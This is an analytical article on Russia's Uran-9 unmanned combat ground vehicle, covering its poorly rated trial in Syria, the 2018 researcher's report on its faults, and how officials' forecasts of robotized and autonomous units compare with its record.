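# The Uran-9 combat robot in Syria and Russian forecasts of robotized ground forces

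## The Uran-9 and what Russian officials predicted for robot forces

The Uran-9 is a Russian unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a land vehicle with no one aboard that is steered by a remote operator or by its own software. It runs on tracks and carries a cannon, and an operator drives it and fires its weapons by radio. Russia sent it to Syria for trials, and in April 2018 a Defence Ministry researcher told a conference in St. Petersburg that it had performed badly there. In the five years before that conference, Russian commanders and ministers had forecast whole units of UGVs, and some of these forecasts included machines able to fight without human direction. Whether the Uran-9's record counts against the forecasts depends on exactly what the officials predicted, much of which was less specific than later accounts suggest.

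### Remote control and autonomy

Under remote control, a human operator runs the vehicle over a control link, which carries commands to the vehicle and sends back video and data. No crew is at risk inside the vehicle, but the operator sees only what the cameras show, and the vehicle receives no commands when the link drops. Autonomy is the vehicle's ability to move, find targets or fight without commands from an operator. A vehicle can be autonomous in some functions but not others. For example, it may follow a route by itself but wait for a person to approve each shot.

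Armies want autonomous vehicles partly because remote control can fail. In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a study from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) note that buildings interfere with radio signals, so an unmanned ground vehicle in a town may lose contact with its operator. A cable avoids this problem but can tangle, and a drone can relay the signal only if it can fly freely. The other solution is software good enough to let the vehicle continue without an operator, but they thought Russia was unlikely to have that in the near future.

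In Russian usage, the word "robot" covers all of these machines. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a survey of Russian military journals for the American research organisation MITRE, cites a 2016 article that sorts robots into generations. The first generation, which is the most widespread, consists of devices that a person controls, and the second consists of semi-autonomous devices. The third, fully autonomous combat robots, would need self-learning systems and better navigation and visual identification. The Uran-9 belongs to the first generation. Thomas found that Russian military authors were still writing in 2019 that only a human using remote control could decide to open fire.

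"Robotization" is the Russian term for bringing unmanned systems into the armed forces on a large scale. It is just as broad, because an army could robotize heavily without owning any vehicle that can fight by itself.

### The Uran-9 as advertised

Rosoboronexport, the Russian state arms exporter, began offering the Uran-9 abroad in 2016. According to Defence Blog's *Russia begins promoting Uran-9 combat robotic system*, the package included two robots for reconnaissance and fire support, a transporter and a mobile control station. Each robot carried a 30 mm 2A72 automatic cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun mounted alongside it and Ataka anti-tank guided missiles, though customers could request a different mix of weapons. The sensors included a laser warning system and equipment to detect, identify and track targets. Rosoboronexport recommended the vehicle for local wars and counter-terrorism,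 including in towns, and promised that it would reduce casualties.

In March 2018, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that the Uran-9 weighs 12 tonnes, also carries Shmel-M rocket flamethrowers, and can destroy targets up to 5,000 metres away by day and 3,000 metres by night (*Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018*).

The control range was shorter, at up to three kilometres between vehicle and operator, or six for a team of vehicles, according to Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian unmanned systems at the American research organisation CNA. Bendett (2018) wrote in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that this range was crucial for machines that "must be operated remotely", and that Russian designers were working on electronics that would make the Uran-9 more autonomous and let the operators sit further back. By the advertised figures, an operator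 could be up to three kilometres behind a vehicle that could hit targets five kilometres ahead of it. With a shorter link, the operator has to move closer to the fighting, and the army loses much of what it gained by removing the crew.

### What officials forecast, 2013 to 2018

Among official statements about future weapons, only targets that give a quantity and a year can be scored strictly. If a general says that a robot unit may become possible, no delay proves him wrong. A government plan can fall behind schedule or lapse, but outsiders cannot measure the delay if they do not know what the plan requires.

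The most ambitious forecast came from General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, in an article of February 2013. Many English-language readers learned of it later from Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, whose remarks appeared in The Washington Times (2015). Work quoted Gerasimov as writing that in the near future "it is possible that a complete roboticized unit will be ...", one able to conduct military operations independently. Work introduced this as something Gerasimov had said "recently", though it was by then nearly three years old, and used it to argue that authoritarian states would drift towards fully automated forces. A company of remotely controlled Uran-9s would not fulfil the forecast, which requires a unit made up entirely of robots that fights on its own. The forecast is also the hardest to prove wrong, because Gerasimov gave no year and claimed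 only that such a unit was possible.

The same newspaper item describes Unicum, the closest thing Russia then had to the software for such a unit. The state broadcaster RT had reported on the system, which was meant to control up to ten robots, assign their roles, choose one as commander and look for targets. Even in RT's enthusiastic account, Unicum requests confirmation from a human operator before the robots destroy anything.

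In 2014 the Defence Ministry adopted a programme to develop military robots, which Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov announced that December in an interview with the ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*. Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) gives the programme's English title as "Creating of Advanced Military Robotics for 2025". Popov said the ministry had also drawn up a concept for using military robots, would train specialists to maintain them, and had set up a robotics commission under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. His reasons were soldiers' health, the length of Russia's border and the need to work in dangerous places such as the Arctic.

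The plan had an end date, but what it was supposed to deliver by then is not public, because the programme is a classified document, as Bendett said in an interview published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2020). Outsiders can confirm that the commission existed and that conferences took place, but not whether the number of UGVs delivered matched the number ordered.

Two officials named Popov made different forecasts about robots in February 2016. Pavel Popov, the deputy minister, told the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* that the ministry was working on a programme to introduce combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield. Special robot units would operate under a single control system, according to the summary in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'*. Of all the ministers' forecasts, this is the clearest prediction of autonomy. To fulfil it,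 the army would have to field at least one unit whose robots fight without an operator's commands. Popov's reported words include no date or number.

In the same article, Viktor Murakhovsky, a Russian military expert, said that Russia was actively developing robots and making continuous progress. He thought that tests of new pattern-recognition algorithms might bring "curious results", but he expected no serious leap forward in robotics until someone had developed artificial intelligence. His view allows for remotely controlled vehicles to improve year by year, but independent ones would need software that did not yet exist.

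Sergei Popov, who headed the ministry's robotics research centre, promised less. According to Sputnik's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016), he said that several next-generation systems already in testing would enter service in the coming years and that the robot programme would be complete by 2025. Formally adopting a few models would fulfil the first prediction, since adoption means only that the army may buy and use them. Popov also spoke of a "rational combination" of soldiers and machines. But Marcinek and Han (2023), in the RAND Corporation study *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, concluded from the Russian literature that the military wanted unmanned systems to replace soldiers more than to assist them. Both views were present in Moscow. Late in 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a former air force commander who by then chaired the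 defence committee of Russia's upper house, said that artificial intelligence would be able to "replace a soldier on the battlefield" (Bendett, *Red Robots Rising*, 2017). At around the same time, the director of the company that makes the Uran vehicles said that humans would keep the final decision on when and how to fire.

Industry executives were more willing to name specific years, though for more modest goals. In May 2017 Aleksei Krivoruchko, chief executive of the arms maker Kalashnikov, said in TASS's *Russia's 20-tonne reconnaissance and attack robot to undergo testing in 2018* (2017) that his company's new combat robot would be tested the following year, a forecast that any test in 2018 would fulfil, whatever the result.

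Shoigu came closest to making a checkable promise. At a public forum on 15 March 2018, a participant asked whether remotely controlled vehicles might soon do the fighting, with people serving only as operators and coordinators. "Why in the near future?" Shoigu replied, and said this was already happening. He said combat robots were nearing the end of their state and field trials, and TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018) quotes him as saying, "I hope that already this year we will start serial production." His forecast was correct if any combat UGV had entered serial production by 31 December 2018. He did not specify a model or a quantity, and "I hope" stops short of a firm commitment. Mine-clearing robots do not count, because he said factories were already producing them.

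The Uran-9 was an obvious candidate. A day after Shoigu spoke, Major General Alexander Mironov, who ran the ministry's research directorate, said that the robot's official tests would finish in 2018. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, reported this and argued that Shoigu had specifically mentioned "remote-controlled" vehicles because battlefield autonomy was "proving elusive" and the government was turning to systems with a human in control. Bendett may well have been right about the technology, but Shoigu's answer is weak evidence of a change of policy, because in the agency reports the phrase "remote-controlled" came from the man who asked the question. Shoigu did accept a description of robot warfare that included operators, and his production forecast could come true without any progress on autonomy.

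Gerasimov returned to the subject nine days later, in a speech to the Academy of Military Sciences that Allik and colleagues quote. He listed robotic weapons, along with precision weapons, among the features of future conflicts. In the quoted passage, he did not mention robot units that fight independently, and he again gave no date.

### The 30 percent goal

Articles about Russian military robots often repeat a forecast that 30 percent of the country's military equipment would be robotic by 2025, but the forecast's origin is hard to trace.

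The Washington Times printed the 30 percent goal on 14 December 2015, attributing it to the Defence Ministry without naming a document or a speaker. Three weeks later a blog post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), credited it to a research programme approved by the Russian Military Industrial Committee. Neither can be traced to a Russian text. The earliest identifiable Russian source is a March 2017 report in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* on a robotics conference outside Moscow. The report survives in English in Sputnik's *Metal Warriors* (2017). It ascribes the figure to a "concept of development and combat use of robotic systems" that ran to 2025. This could be the concept that Pavel Popov mentioned in 2014, but the report does not quote it. Thomas cites an article from later in 2017 in the army journal *Armeyskiy Sbornik*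 that also gives the figure. It was written by S. Popov, in all likelihood the head of the robotics centre.

The same 30 percent figure also appears in forecasts about US forces. In a 2016 paper that Allik and colleagues quote, the Russian author Sergei Makarenko wrote that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030, and that units equipped with them would become two to two and a half times as capable. According to an article on the trade website Army Recognition, US ground forces would reach 30 percent by 2025.

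| Where the figure appears | Whose forces | 30 percent of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times, December 2015 | Russia | military hardware | 2025 |
| The Dragon's Tales, January 2016 | Russia | "combat power" | 2025 |
| Makarenko, 2016, in Allik and colleagues | United States | combat vehicles | 2030 |
| Army Recognition, undated | United States | ground forces | 2025 |
| Sputnik, March 2017 | Russia | all military equipment | 2025 |
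| S. Popov, 2017, in Thomas | Russia | the army's weapons and hardware | 2025 |

The dates do not prove that Russian planners borrowed an American forecast and made it their own goal, since the Russian version was in print in Washington before Makarenko's paper came out. Borrowing would still fit the account by Allik and colleagues, who describe Russian robotics as driven by the belief that rival armies were pursuing the same thing.

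The differences in the third column matter more for scoring. Thirty percent of combat vehicles would mean thousands of UGVs. Thirty percent of all equipment might be reachable with small drones, of which the forces already had almost 1,800 in 2018 by Shoigu's count, up from 160 a few years before. Because Russian usage counts remotely controlled machines as robots, the army could meet the target under any of these definitions without a single autonomous vehicle. *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), Re: Russia's summary of the RAND study, similarly objects that the share was attainable only on paper, because Russian documents apply terms such as "robotic systems" to the plain automation of equipment that people used to work by hand. A very low share in 2025 would therefore be a failure under every definition, but an official announcement of success would mean little until someone published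 the count.

### The battle in Latakia that probably never happened

On 25 December 2015, the Russian state-funded outlet Sputnik reported that ten Russian combat robots had helped Syrian government troops take a hill in Latakia province. The robots, six Platform-Ms and four Argos, were reportedly controlled from a Russian command post. Sputnik said that about 70 rebels and no Syrian soldiers had died. For a short time, the report seemed to show that robots had won a battle.

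Bellingcat's open-source investigation *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* traces the report from Sputnik to a LiveJournal blog post from the day before, and from there to a 20 December post on the Russian social network Maxpark. The man who wrote the Maxpark post had no visible connection to either army. One of his pictures came from a news broadcast about fighting between Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and his photographs of robots came from training exercises.

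A real offensive had taken place at that spot. Syrian television filmed it, and Bellingcat matched the tower and landscape in the footage to satellite images. No robots appear in the broadcast, and other reports put the rebel dead at 20 or a little over 25. Bellingcat concluded that Syria "almost certainly" had not used Russian combat robots there, but allowed that Sputnik might have had inside knowledge. Bendett wrote in 2017 that the battle probably did not take place, but he was relying on an international investigation, most likely Bellingcat's, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

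In 2018 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, confirmed that the military had tested the Uran-9 in Syria.

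## What the 2018 conference report said about the trial in Syria

Borisov made this statement in May 2018. Hollings reports in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria* that Borisov told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the Uran-9 and the Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, were "well-proven in Syria". A month earlier, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the 3rd Central Research Institute of Borisov's own ministry, had told a conference in St. Petersburg nearly the opposite. He reported that operators could reliably control the Uran-9 only from a few hundred metres away and repeatedly lost contact with it. They could not identify targets beyond two kilometres, and the vehicle had to stop before it could fire. He concluded that Russia's combat UGVs could not do their job in ordinary combat, and he expected such systems to remain ineffective for another 10 to 15 years.

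### Where the findings come from

In June 2018, Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* brought the findings to a wide public, listing the faults and including a picture of a page from the report. The blog btvtinfo (2019) later posted a rough English version of what appears to be the same page. This version includes faults that Defence Blog left out, so its author probably worked from the document itself. Bendett gives Anisimov's general conclusions at much greater length than Defence Blog does, so he too had probably seen more of the report. The three accounts agree on the main figures, which suggests that the document was copied correctly but does not show that it is right. Bendett qualified his discussion with the words "if true".

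Much of the later coverage goes back to Defence Blog. Business Insider's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018) cited Popular Mechanics, which had cited Defence Blog, and "low-rise buildings" became "high-rise buildings" in the retelling. The error makes the vehicle's performance look less poor, since tall buildings would better explain a weak signal.

Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) shares whole phrases with Business Insider, including the one about high-rise buildings, but gives a control range of only 33 to 54 metres. This is almost certainly a conversion error. Business Insider had converted 300 and 500 metres to 984 and 1,640 feet. Dividing those numbers by 30.48, the number of centimetres in a foot, gives about 32 and 54.

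A year later, Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) described an internal report by the British arms company BAE Systems, which a Spanish analyst had posted on Twitter. The report made the same criticisms and gave the same estimate of 10 to 15 years. It probably drew on an article from that January, The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, or on a source common to both, and it shows no independent knowledge of the trial. Its wording closely follows the article's. Both texts call the sensors and weapons "useless" on the move, mention "significant delays" after "fire commands", and put UGVs 10 to 15 years away from "such complex tasks".

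English-language accounts call Anisimov a "Senior Research Officer". The Russian title is most likely *starshiy nauchny sotrudnik* (senior researcher), a research institute grade that civilians can hold, not a military rank. The findings therefore come from one named researcher, not from a group of officers who had used the vehicle in battle. None of the accounts mention whether Anisimov had been in Syria.

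The same accounts call the conference the 10th in its series, which is probably wrong. Karapetyan's *We Know What Lies on the Scales Now* (2022) describes the 25th conference of that name, held at the same naval academy in April 2022. If the series was annual, the 2018 conference was the 21st, and someone may have misread a Roman numeral. The mistake is no reason to doubt that the conference took place. The speakers in 2022 included a general from the ministry's weapons committee and the heads of several military academies, and they discussed procurement and lessons from Syria. A ministry researcher could plausibly have described a weapon's faults to such an audience.

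Anisimov's account is also more believable than Borisov's praise, because Russia was trying to export the Uran-9 and Anisimov's ministry institute had no obvious reason to invent failures.

### When the vehicles went to Syria, and how many

The report is the best evidence that the Uran-9 went to Syria at all. Hollings pointed out that nobody had published an independent sighting of it there, although Russia had often shown the Uran-6 at work and wanted publicity for the Uran-9. Officials did release one blurry image, but most observers think it shows a modified T-55 tank of the Syrian army. Bendett, whom Hollings quotes, would have expected such tests to get major coverage in Russia, but acknowledged that the army might have held them in secret. The trial therefore does not count as verified combat use, which requires footage, wreckage or independent reporting. Both men who described it worked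 for the ministry, and none of the accounts describe a specific engagement with an enemy.

The date of the deployment is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Syrian Reality Defeats Russian Robotank* (2019) puts it in 2016, without naming a source. But in January 2017, Viktor Murakhovsky, the military expert who had been sceptical about a leap forward in robotics, still spoke of it only as a possibility. In Sputnik's *Russia Mulls Sending Uran-9 Combat Robots to Syria* (2017), he named three other Russian ground robots that he said were already in use in Syria, and did not rule out the Uran-9 joining them.

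Army Recognition dates the deployment to May 2017. Business Insider gives May without a year, but it cannot have been May 2018 because Anisimov presented the results that April. Its writer may have confused the month of the official announcement with the month of the deployment. Keller (2018), in *Russia’s Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, mentions March, apparently as the month when officials confirmed the tests. The only firm limit comes from the conference, which shows that the trial had produced results by early April 2018.

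The number of vehicles is just as unclear. Only StrategyPage gives a figure for Syria, two. The National Interest reports that the army bought 22 Uran-9s in 2016, but does not say how many went to Syria. Bendett notes that the vehicles were supposed to work in teams of three or four. Without this number, it is impossible to tell whether each breakdown affected a different vehicle or one faulty vehicle accounted for most of them.

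### The control link

Among low-rise buildings, operators could keep steady control at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres, or 10 to 17 percent of the advertised three kilometres. Because area depends on the square of the distance, a vehicle could cover only 1 to 3 percent of the area around its control post that the advertised range would allow. The comparison is slightly unfair to the manufacturer, because radio range depends on terrain and the trial figure is for built-up areas, but Rosoboronexport had recommended the Uran-9 for use in towns.

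The operator and a commander sit in an armoured six-wheeled truck. The National Interest points out that the enemy can probably fire on the truck too at these distances. If the Uran-9 is 500 metres ahead of the truck and meets an enemy 500 metres further on, the truck is only a kilometre from that enemy. Jamming could shorten the control range further. None of the accounts mention jamming during the trial, so the Uran-9 might have performed worse against an enemy with good electronic warfare equipment than Anisimov reported.

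Operators also lost control entirely 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Keller notes that "loss of control" is unclear, but takes it to mean that the vehicle stopped working rather than ran amok. In a firefight, a minute without commands could leave the vehicle in the open, unable to take cover or shoot back. After an hour, soldiers would have to abandon a 12-tonne vehicle and its missiles or go out to fetch it, which is the sort of risk the robot was supposed to remove. According to The National Interest, the vehicle has a limited ability to steer around obstacles on a pre-programmed path after the signal drops, but there is no record of this helping in Syria.

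The losses of control add up to at most 3 hours and 17 minutes, with 17 minutes for the short ones and three hours for the two long ones. This total does not give a failure rate, because nobody has published the hours of operation. The vehicles could have been out of control for about a third of the time if they ran for ten hours in total, or about 3 percent if they ran for 100. Even the lower figure would be a poor guide to the damage, because a single loss of control lasting an hour and a half can end a mission.

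### Sensors, weapons and running gear

The electro-optical sensors could detect and identify targets no more than two kilometres away. The National Interest gives their advertised daytime range as about six kilometres. It gives the anti-tank missiles about the same range, slightly more than the five kilometres Interfax reported, so they could fly about four kilometres further than the operator could see. Another unit might report a more distant target, but StrategyPage notes that the missiles also need some control from the operator after launch. The short sensor range would matter most in open country. In towns, where few targets are visible from two kilometres away, the radio link was the bigger problem.

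According to btvtinfo, the gunners' screens showed a low-resolution monochrome picture, and the sight's thermal channel, which is needed at night, failed twice.

A separate optical station, the OCH-4, was supposed to find enemy observers and gunners by detecting their optical devices, but it could not do this and produced many false signals from the ground and the air. Operators have to spend time checking each signal, and the device is worthless if they start ignoring them. Overt Defense reported instead that the station could not spot enemy drones, apparently misreading the finding about false signals in the air.

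The 30 mm cannon had one failure and six "delays", which were more likely stoppages than slow responses to fire commands. The Russian word for delay, *zaderzhka*, is also the ordinary term for a stoppage in a gun, and btvtinfo lists the six cases under the operation of the cannon. It lists them next to eight cases involving the missiles' launch circuits, which were apparently also failures. The National Interest took the delays to be slow responses, and StrategyPage describes lags of up to a minute.

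The difference matters because a slow response would be a fault of remote control, whereas any vehicle with this cannon could have a stoppage. A stoppage would still be worse on the Uran-9, since nobody is on board to try to clear it. The reports do not give the number of rounds fired, so the cannon's failure rate cannot be calculated either. Seven malfunctions would mean about one for every 57 rounds if the trial used 400 rounds, and about one for every 5,700 if it used 40,000. According to Sputnik, the cannon fires 350 to 400 rounds a minute.

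The Uran-9's weapons, sights and reconnaissance devices were not stabilized, meaning that no machinery kept them on target while the vehicle moved. It had to halt to fire, so it could not shoot while keeping up with advancing infantry, and each stop made it an easier target. One trial is enough to establish this fault because it was part of the design, not a breakdown that might happen more or less often. It was visible beforehand in a publicly released test video, in which Bendett noticed that the Uran-9 fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary. That test also took place in a large open field, where the radio link had few obstacles.

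Finally, the support and guide rollers and the suspension springs were unreliable. The vehicle needed repairs in the field and could not stay in close combat for long. A tank crew can do some of these repairs itself, but mechanics have to go out to a UGV.

StrategyPage links most of these faults. It says the control link carried too little data, so operators had a poor view and damaged the running gear by driving into rubble and tree stumps that a human driver would have avoided. When the cannon fired, the vibration made the sensors useless until the shaking stopped. If this is right, a better radio link would have solved several problems, whereas separate faults would have required a much broader redesign. The National Interest, citing the defence publisher Jane's, reports that the manufacturer was later working on the link's bandwidth, which gives the explanation some support. But StrategyPage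 does not name its sources, and none of the accounts of Anisimov's report trace one fault to another.

### Anisimov's conclusions and his forecast

Armies hold trials in war zones partly to find flaws that peacetime tests miss. sgtbobittai's *So the Russian army sent unmanned tanks to Syria* (2018) quotes Popular Mechanics making this point about the Uran-9. Engineers can strengthen springs and add stabilization, so an early model's faults are weak evidence about later models. Anisimov, however, drew conclusions about combat UGVs in general.

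According to Bendett's summary, Anisimov named four problems that developers faced worldwide: UGVs had little autonomy, their command and maintenance involved little automation, their communication range was short, and they had trouble telling friend from foe. The Syrian trial directly supports only the point about communication range. Anisimov also argued that an operator watching through cameras from a safe distance may not understand what is happening around the vehicle in time to respond. Sturdier running gear would not solve that problem. His proposed remedies included secure communication channels, navigation that works without satellites, better optics and more automated command systems.

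Until then, he recommended using UGVs only to help storm fixed, well-defended positions, in one-time attacks and preferably while stationary, with repair crews close by. This advice fits the faults because a fixed target is easier to find, a halted vehicle does not need stabilization, and mechanics can deal with the running gear. He also wanted UGVs always to fight alongside other troops, because a breakdown could endanger the whole mission. Others in the Russian army had bigger plans. Thomas describes a 2017 article in *Armeyskiy Sbornik* that set out a separate battalion and a separate regiment of robots, which could cover gaps in a defence or prevent breakthroughs. Anisimov's advice would rule out sending such units into battle by themselves.

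Anisimov forecast that unmanned systems would be unable to take part effectively in combat for the next 10 to 15 years, or until between 2028 and 2033. He must have meant ground systems, since Russian drones were already flying more hours over Syria than crewed aircraft, according to Bendett. He therefore expected effective combat UGVs three to eight years after the ministry's robotics programme was due to end in 2025.

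This is compatible with Shoigu's hope for serial production in 2018, because a vehicle can enter production even if it performs poorly in combat. It is much harder to reconcile with Pavel Popov's talk of robots acting independently on the battlefield. Anisimov did not reject that goal. Like planners in the US Army, he expected robots to gradually become "smart", form networks and operate in swarms.

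The estimate of 10 to 15 years is a specialist's judgement about how quickly several technologies will improve, and one trial of one model cannot confirm it. Unlike Gerasimov and Popov, Anisimov gave a period of years. Effective use of Russian UGVs in regular combat before 2028 would prove him wrong, although he did not define what would count as effective.

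## How the report was read and how Russia answered it

Anisimov's verdict covered combat UGVs as a class and applied only to ordinary combat, but the popular press turned it into a verdict on the Uran-9 in every kind of fighting. Keller (2019), in *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*, wrote that six months earlier the Uran-9 had been "completely unsuitable for combat of any kind". The trial supports a harsh judgement of the vehicles Russia sent to Syria. But Anisimov still saw a use for such vehicles against fixed positions. Keller conceded that the manufacturer might have fixed the faults since then, although he suspected that the upgrades were a cover for bad engineering.

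### Failed product or test bed

Bendett, who qualified his discussion of the findings with "if true", called the Uran-9 "still a test bed". Trials are meant to find faults, and he thought these would be unsurprising if Syria was the vehicle's first test of that kind. But the ministry had already been testing it on ranges for some time, and so many failures at once suggested to him that Russian work on combat UGVs had larger problems. He saw a warning for the developers of the Soratnik, Vikhr and Nerekhta, combat UGVs that engineers were then evaluating only on well-managed ranges.

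"Test bed" fairly describes a vehicle with unstabilized weapons and an unreliable radio link, but the term is awkward because Rosoboronexport had been advertising the Uran-9 to foreign armies for two years. Bendett's explanation was that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes talk up a new weapon to create demand before anyone has shown that it can withstand combat.

Allik and colleagues were more impressed by the Russian approach. They objected to Western observers who dismissed Russian robots as failures or as a "Potemkin village", a facade put up for show. They called Russia's way of innovating "tolerant of risk and failure". They wrote that many of the field tests had failed, but that the failures had taught the Russian military and its suppliers things that many NATO members had no chance to learn.

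Figures from Shoigu give this reading some support. In September 2019 he said that Russia had fine-tuned some 300 types of weapons after using them in Syria and had withdrawn another 12 that had once seemed promising, TASS reported. One of the improved weapons was the Kalibr cruise missile, whose flight instructions had taken so long to load that it could miss its target. Shoigu would not name the 12 failures, according to Army Recognition's *Russia upgrades Kalibr after Syria campaign* (2019). If his numbers are right, the military dropped fewer than one in 25 of the weapons he counted and kept and improved the rest, so its decision to continue with the Uran-9 is little evidence of how well the vehicle worked.

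Marcinek and Han found that the Russian military wanted machines to replace soldiers, and judged that Russia was behind the United States, Israel, China and others. They gave the example of Russia's first armed drone, which entered service only in late 2020. This is good evidence of a lag in aircraft, but a lag in ground vehicles was harder to see. Allik and colleagues noted that no NATO country had yet deployed UGVs with a significant effect on operations, and Anisimov had described the main technical problems as worldwide. Russia was more clearly short of its own goal than behind its rivals, because a vehicle does not replace soldiers if people have to drive it, watch its screens and repair it from close behind.

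### What the manufacturer admitted

The first Russian answer came in September 2018 from an unnamed industry source, who said that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (Jane's, 2018) reported the claim and listed improvements under way to the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth. The upgraded vehicle would also carry 12 Shmel rockets, twice as many as before.

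The source gave no figures for the "high performance", and the list weakens the claim. Short range was one of Anisimov's main complaints, and StrategyPage attributed several of the others to too little bandwidth. The mention of response time makes it more likely that the vehicle had been slow to respond to commands, in addition to any stoppages of the cannon. The list omits stabilization, the rollers and the springs, and the extra rockets would not have corrected any of the faults.

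Keller wrote that "we know" the source's claim to be false, although the only evidence against it at that point came from Anisimov. Better evidence came from Vladimir Dmitriev, general director of Kalashnikov, which had taken over the Uran-9's manufacturer. Defense Mirror's *All-Robot Russian Military Unit to be Established Soon* (2021) quotes him saying that the tests in Syria had revealed shortcomings in control, mobility and reconnaissance, and that engineers had "rectified" them.

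Dmitriev's admission is believable because he was trying to sell the vehicle and had a strong reason to deny that it had failed. Bendett's caveat, "if true", therefore largely no longer applies to the three areas Dmitriev named, though the admission does not confirm any of Anisimov's numbers. Dmitriev's assurance that the engineers had solved the problems is less credible, because it served his company and he gave no measurements to support it.

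The timing leaves open whether the company had fixed the weaknesses. *Russia officially equips Uran-9 combat robot* (Nguyen, 2019) relays an RT report in which Dmitriev said in January 2019 that experience from Syria had helped the company overcome them before mass production. This was nine months after the conference, although engineers could have started work as soon as the trial ended. They could plausibly have fitted stronger springs in that time, but making a radio link work reliably in towns is a much harder problem.

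Published specifications also do not show whether the control link improved after the trial. In mid-2019, *Russia to export armed ground robots* (Fediushko 2019) still gave the control range as up to three kilometres, the same figure as before the trial, although operators in Syria had fallen far short of it among buildings. Fediushko also reported that foreign customers had begun to ask about an export version, which gave the company a further reason to present the problems as solved.

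### Adopted, but still on trial

Also in January 2019, Dmitriev announced that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9. Keller's article opened with "It's official", but the announcement came from the seller. About five months later, Fediushko wrote that there was still "no official confirmation of the adoption".

Later statements from the army are hard to reconcile with Dmitriev's. In December 2020 General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, said that the Uran-9's state trials would finish that year (TASS's *Russia’s Uran-9 robotic combat system to complete trials in 2020* (2020)). Mironov, the ministry's research chief, and the source who spoke to Jane's had both expected the official tests to end in 2018. In October 2021 Salyukov said that the Ground Forces would accept the vehicle into service during 2022, as Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes. That step would have been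 unnecessary if the army had formally adopted the Uran-9 in January 2019.

These statements can be reconciled if, as Army Recognition's *Russian Uran-9 combat UGV to complete trials in 2020* (2020) reports, the Uran-9 entered service in January 2019 "while still undergoing various trials". The press office of the Eastern Military District said that the district's engineering units had received a batch of Uran-6 and Uran-9 vehicles during 2019, according to TASS's *Troops in Russia’s east receive robotic mine clearance and tank killer vehicles*. Most likely, the army took a small number for experimental use and Dmitriev called this adoption. In any case, adoption would not show that the faults had been fixed.

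Dmitriev's announcement is more useful for checking whether serial production started in 2018, as Shoigu had hoped. Military Periscope (2019) understood Dmitriev to say that the first production lot was nearly complete. If so, work on these 12-tonne vehicles must have begun before the end of 2018, and Shoigu was right. In Nguyen's version, however, the company was only "about to produce" the first batch, so Shoigu would have been slightly too optimistic. Keller quotes the odd phrase "suitable for completion", which is probably a mistranslation of the Russian for "nearing completion" and so supports Military Periscope's version. Both versions rest on the manufacturer's word, and the size of the lot is unknown.

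### The first unit and its exercises

In April 2021 the Defence Ministry announced that it would soon set up its first strike robot unit, with five Uran-9 systems, or 20 combat vehicles. Douro (2021), in *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21*, reports that the ministry received the five systems that month, each with four vehicles and a command post on a KamAZ truck. An experimental unit at one of the ministry's research centres was to train their operators.

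The ministry had described a unit armed with robots, with soldiers at the controls, although Defense Mirror's headline called it an "all-robot" unit. The ministry did not suggest in its announcement that the vehicles would fight without an operator's commands. As described, the unit resembles the special robot units that Pavel Popov forecast in 2016. Defense Mirror adds that the Uran-9 was part of the army's unified tactical control system, which Popov had also wanted.

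Army Recognition reports that the Uran-9 had already appeared in Vostok-2018, a large exercise, but gives no results. According to Defense Mirror, the army used the vehicle only as a separate system before 2021. In September 2021, during Zapad-2021, a joint exercise with Belarus, Uran-9s joined defending units on the Mulino range east of Moscow and covered infantry as it changed position. TASS (2021) reported that the ministry called this the first use of the Uran-9 and the smaller Nerekhta within regular formations.

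Putting the robots among other troops matched Anisimov's advice that UGVs should never fight alone. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue et al., 2021), a Chatham House study published that same month, still treated it as an open question whether UGVs could function effectively with manned formations. The defensive role was also less demanding, because a defending vehicle can wait in position and fire from a halt. The exercise would therefore not have revealed whether engineers had stabilized the weapons.

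### Hits at three to five kilometres

The ministry said that the Uran-9s had destroyed mock enemy troops and vehicles at distances of 3,000 to 5,000 metres with missiles, rocket flamethrowers, cannon and machine guns. This cannot be true of every weapon on the list, since the effective range of a 7.62 mm machine gun is far short of 3,000 metres. Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021) gives the same list in Russian, so the error did not come from translation. Cranny-Evans's article in Military Technology (2021) more plausibly credits the hits beyond three kilometres to the Ataka missiles.

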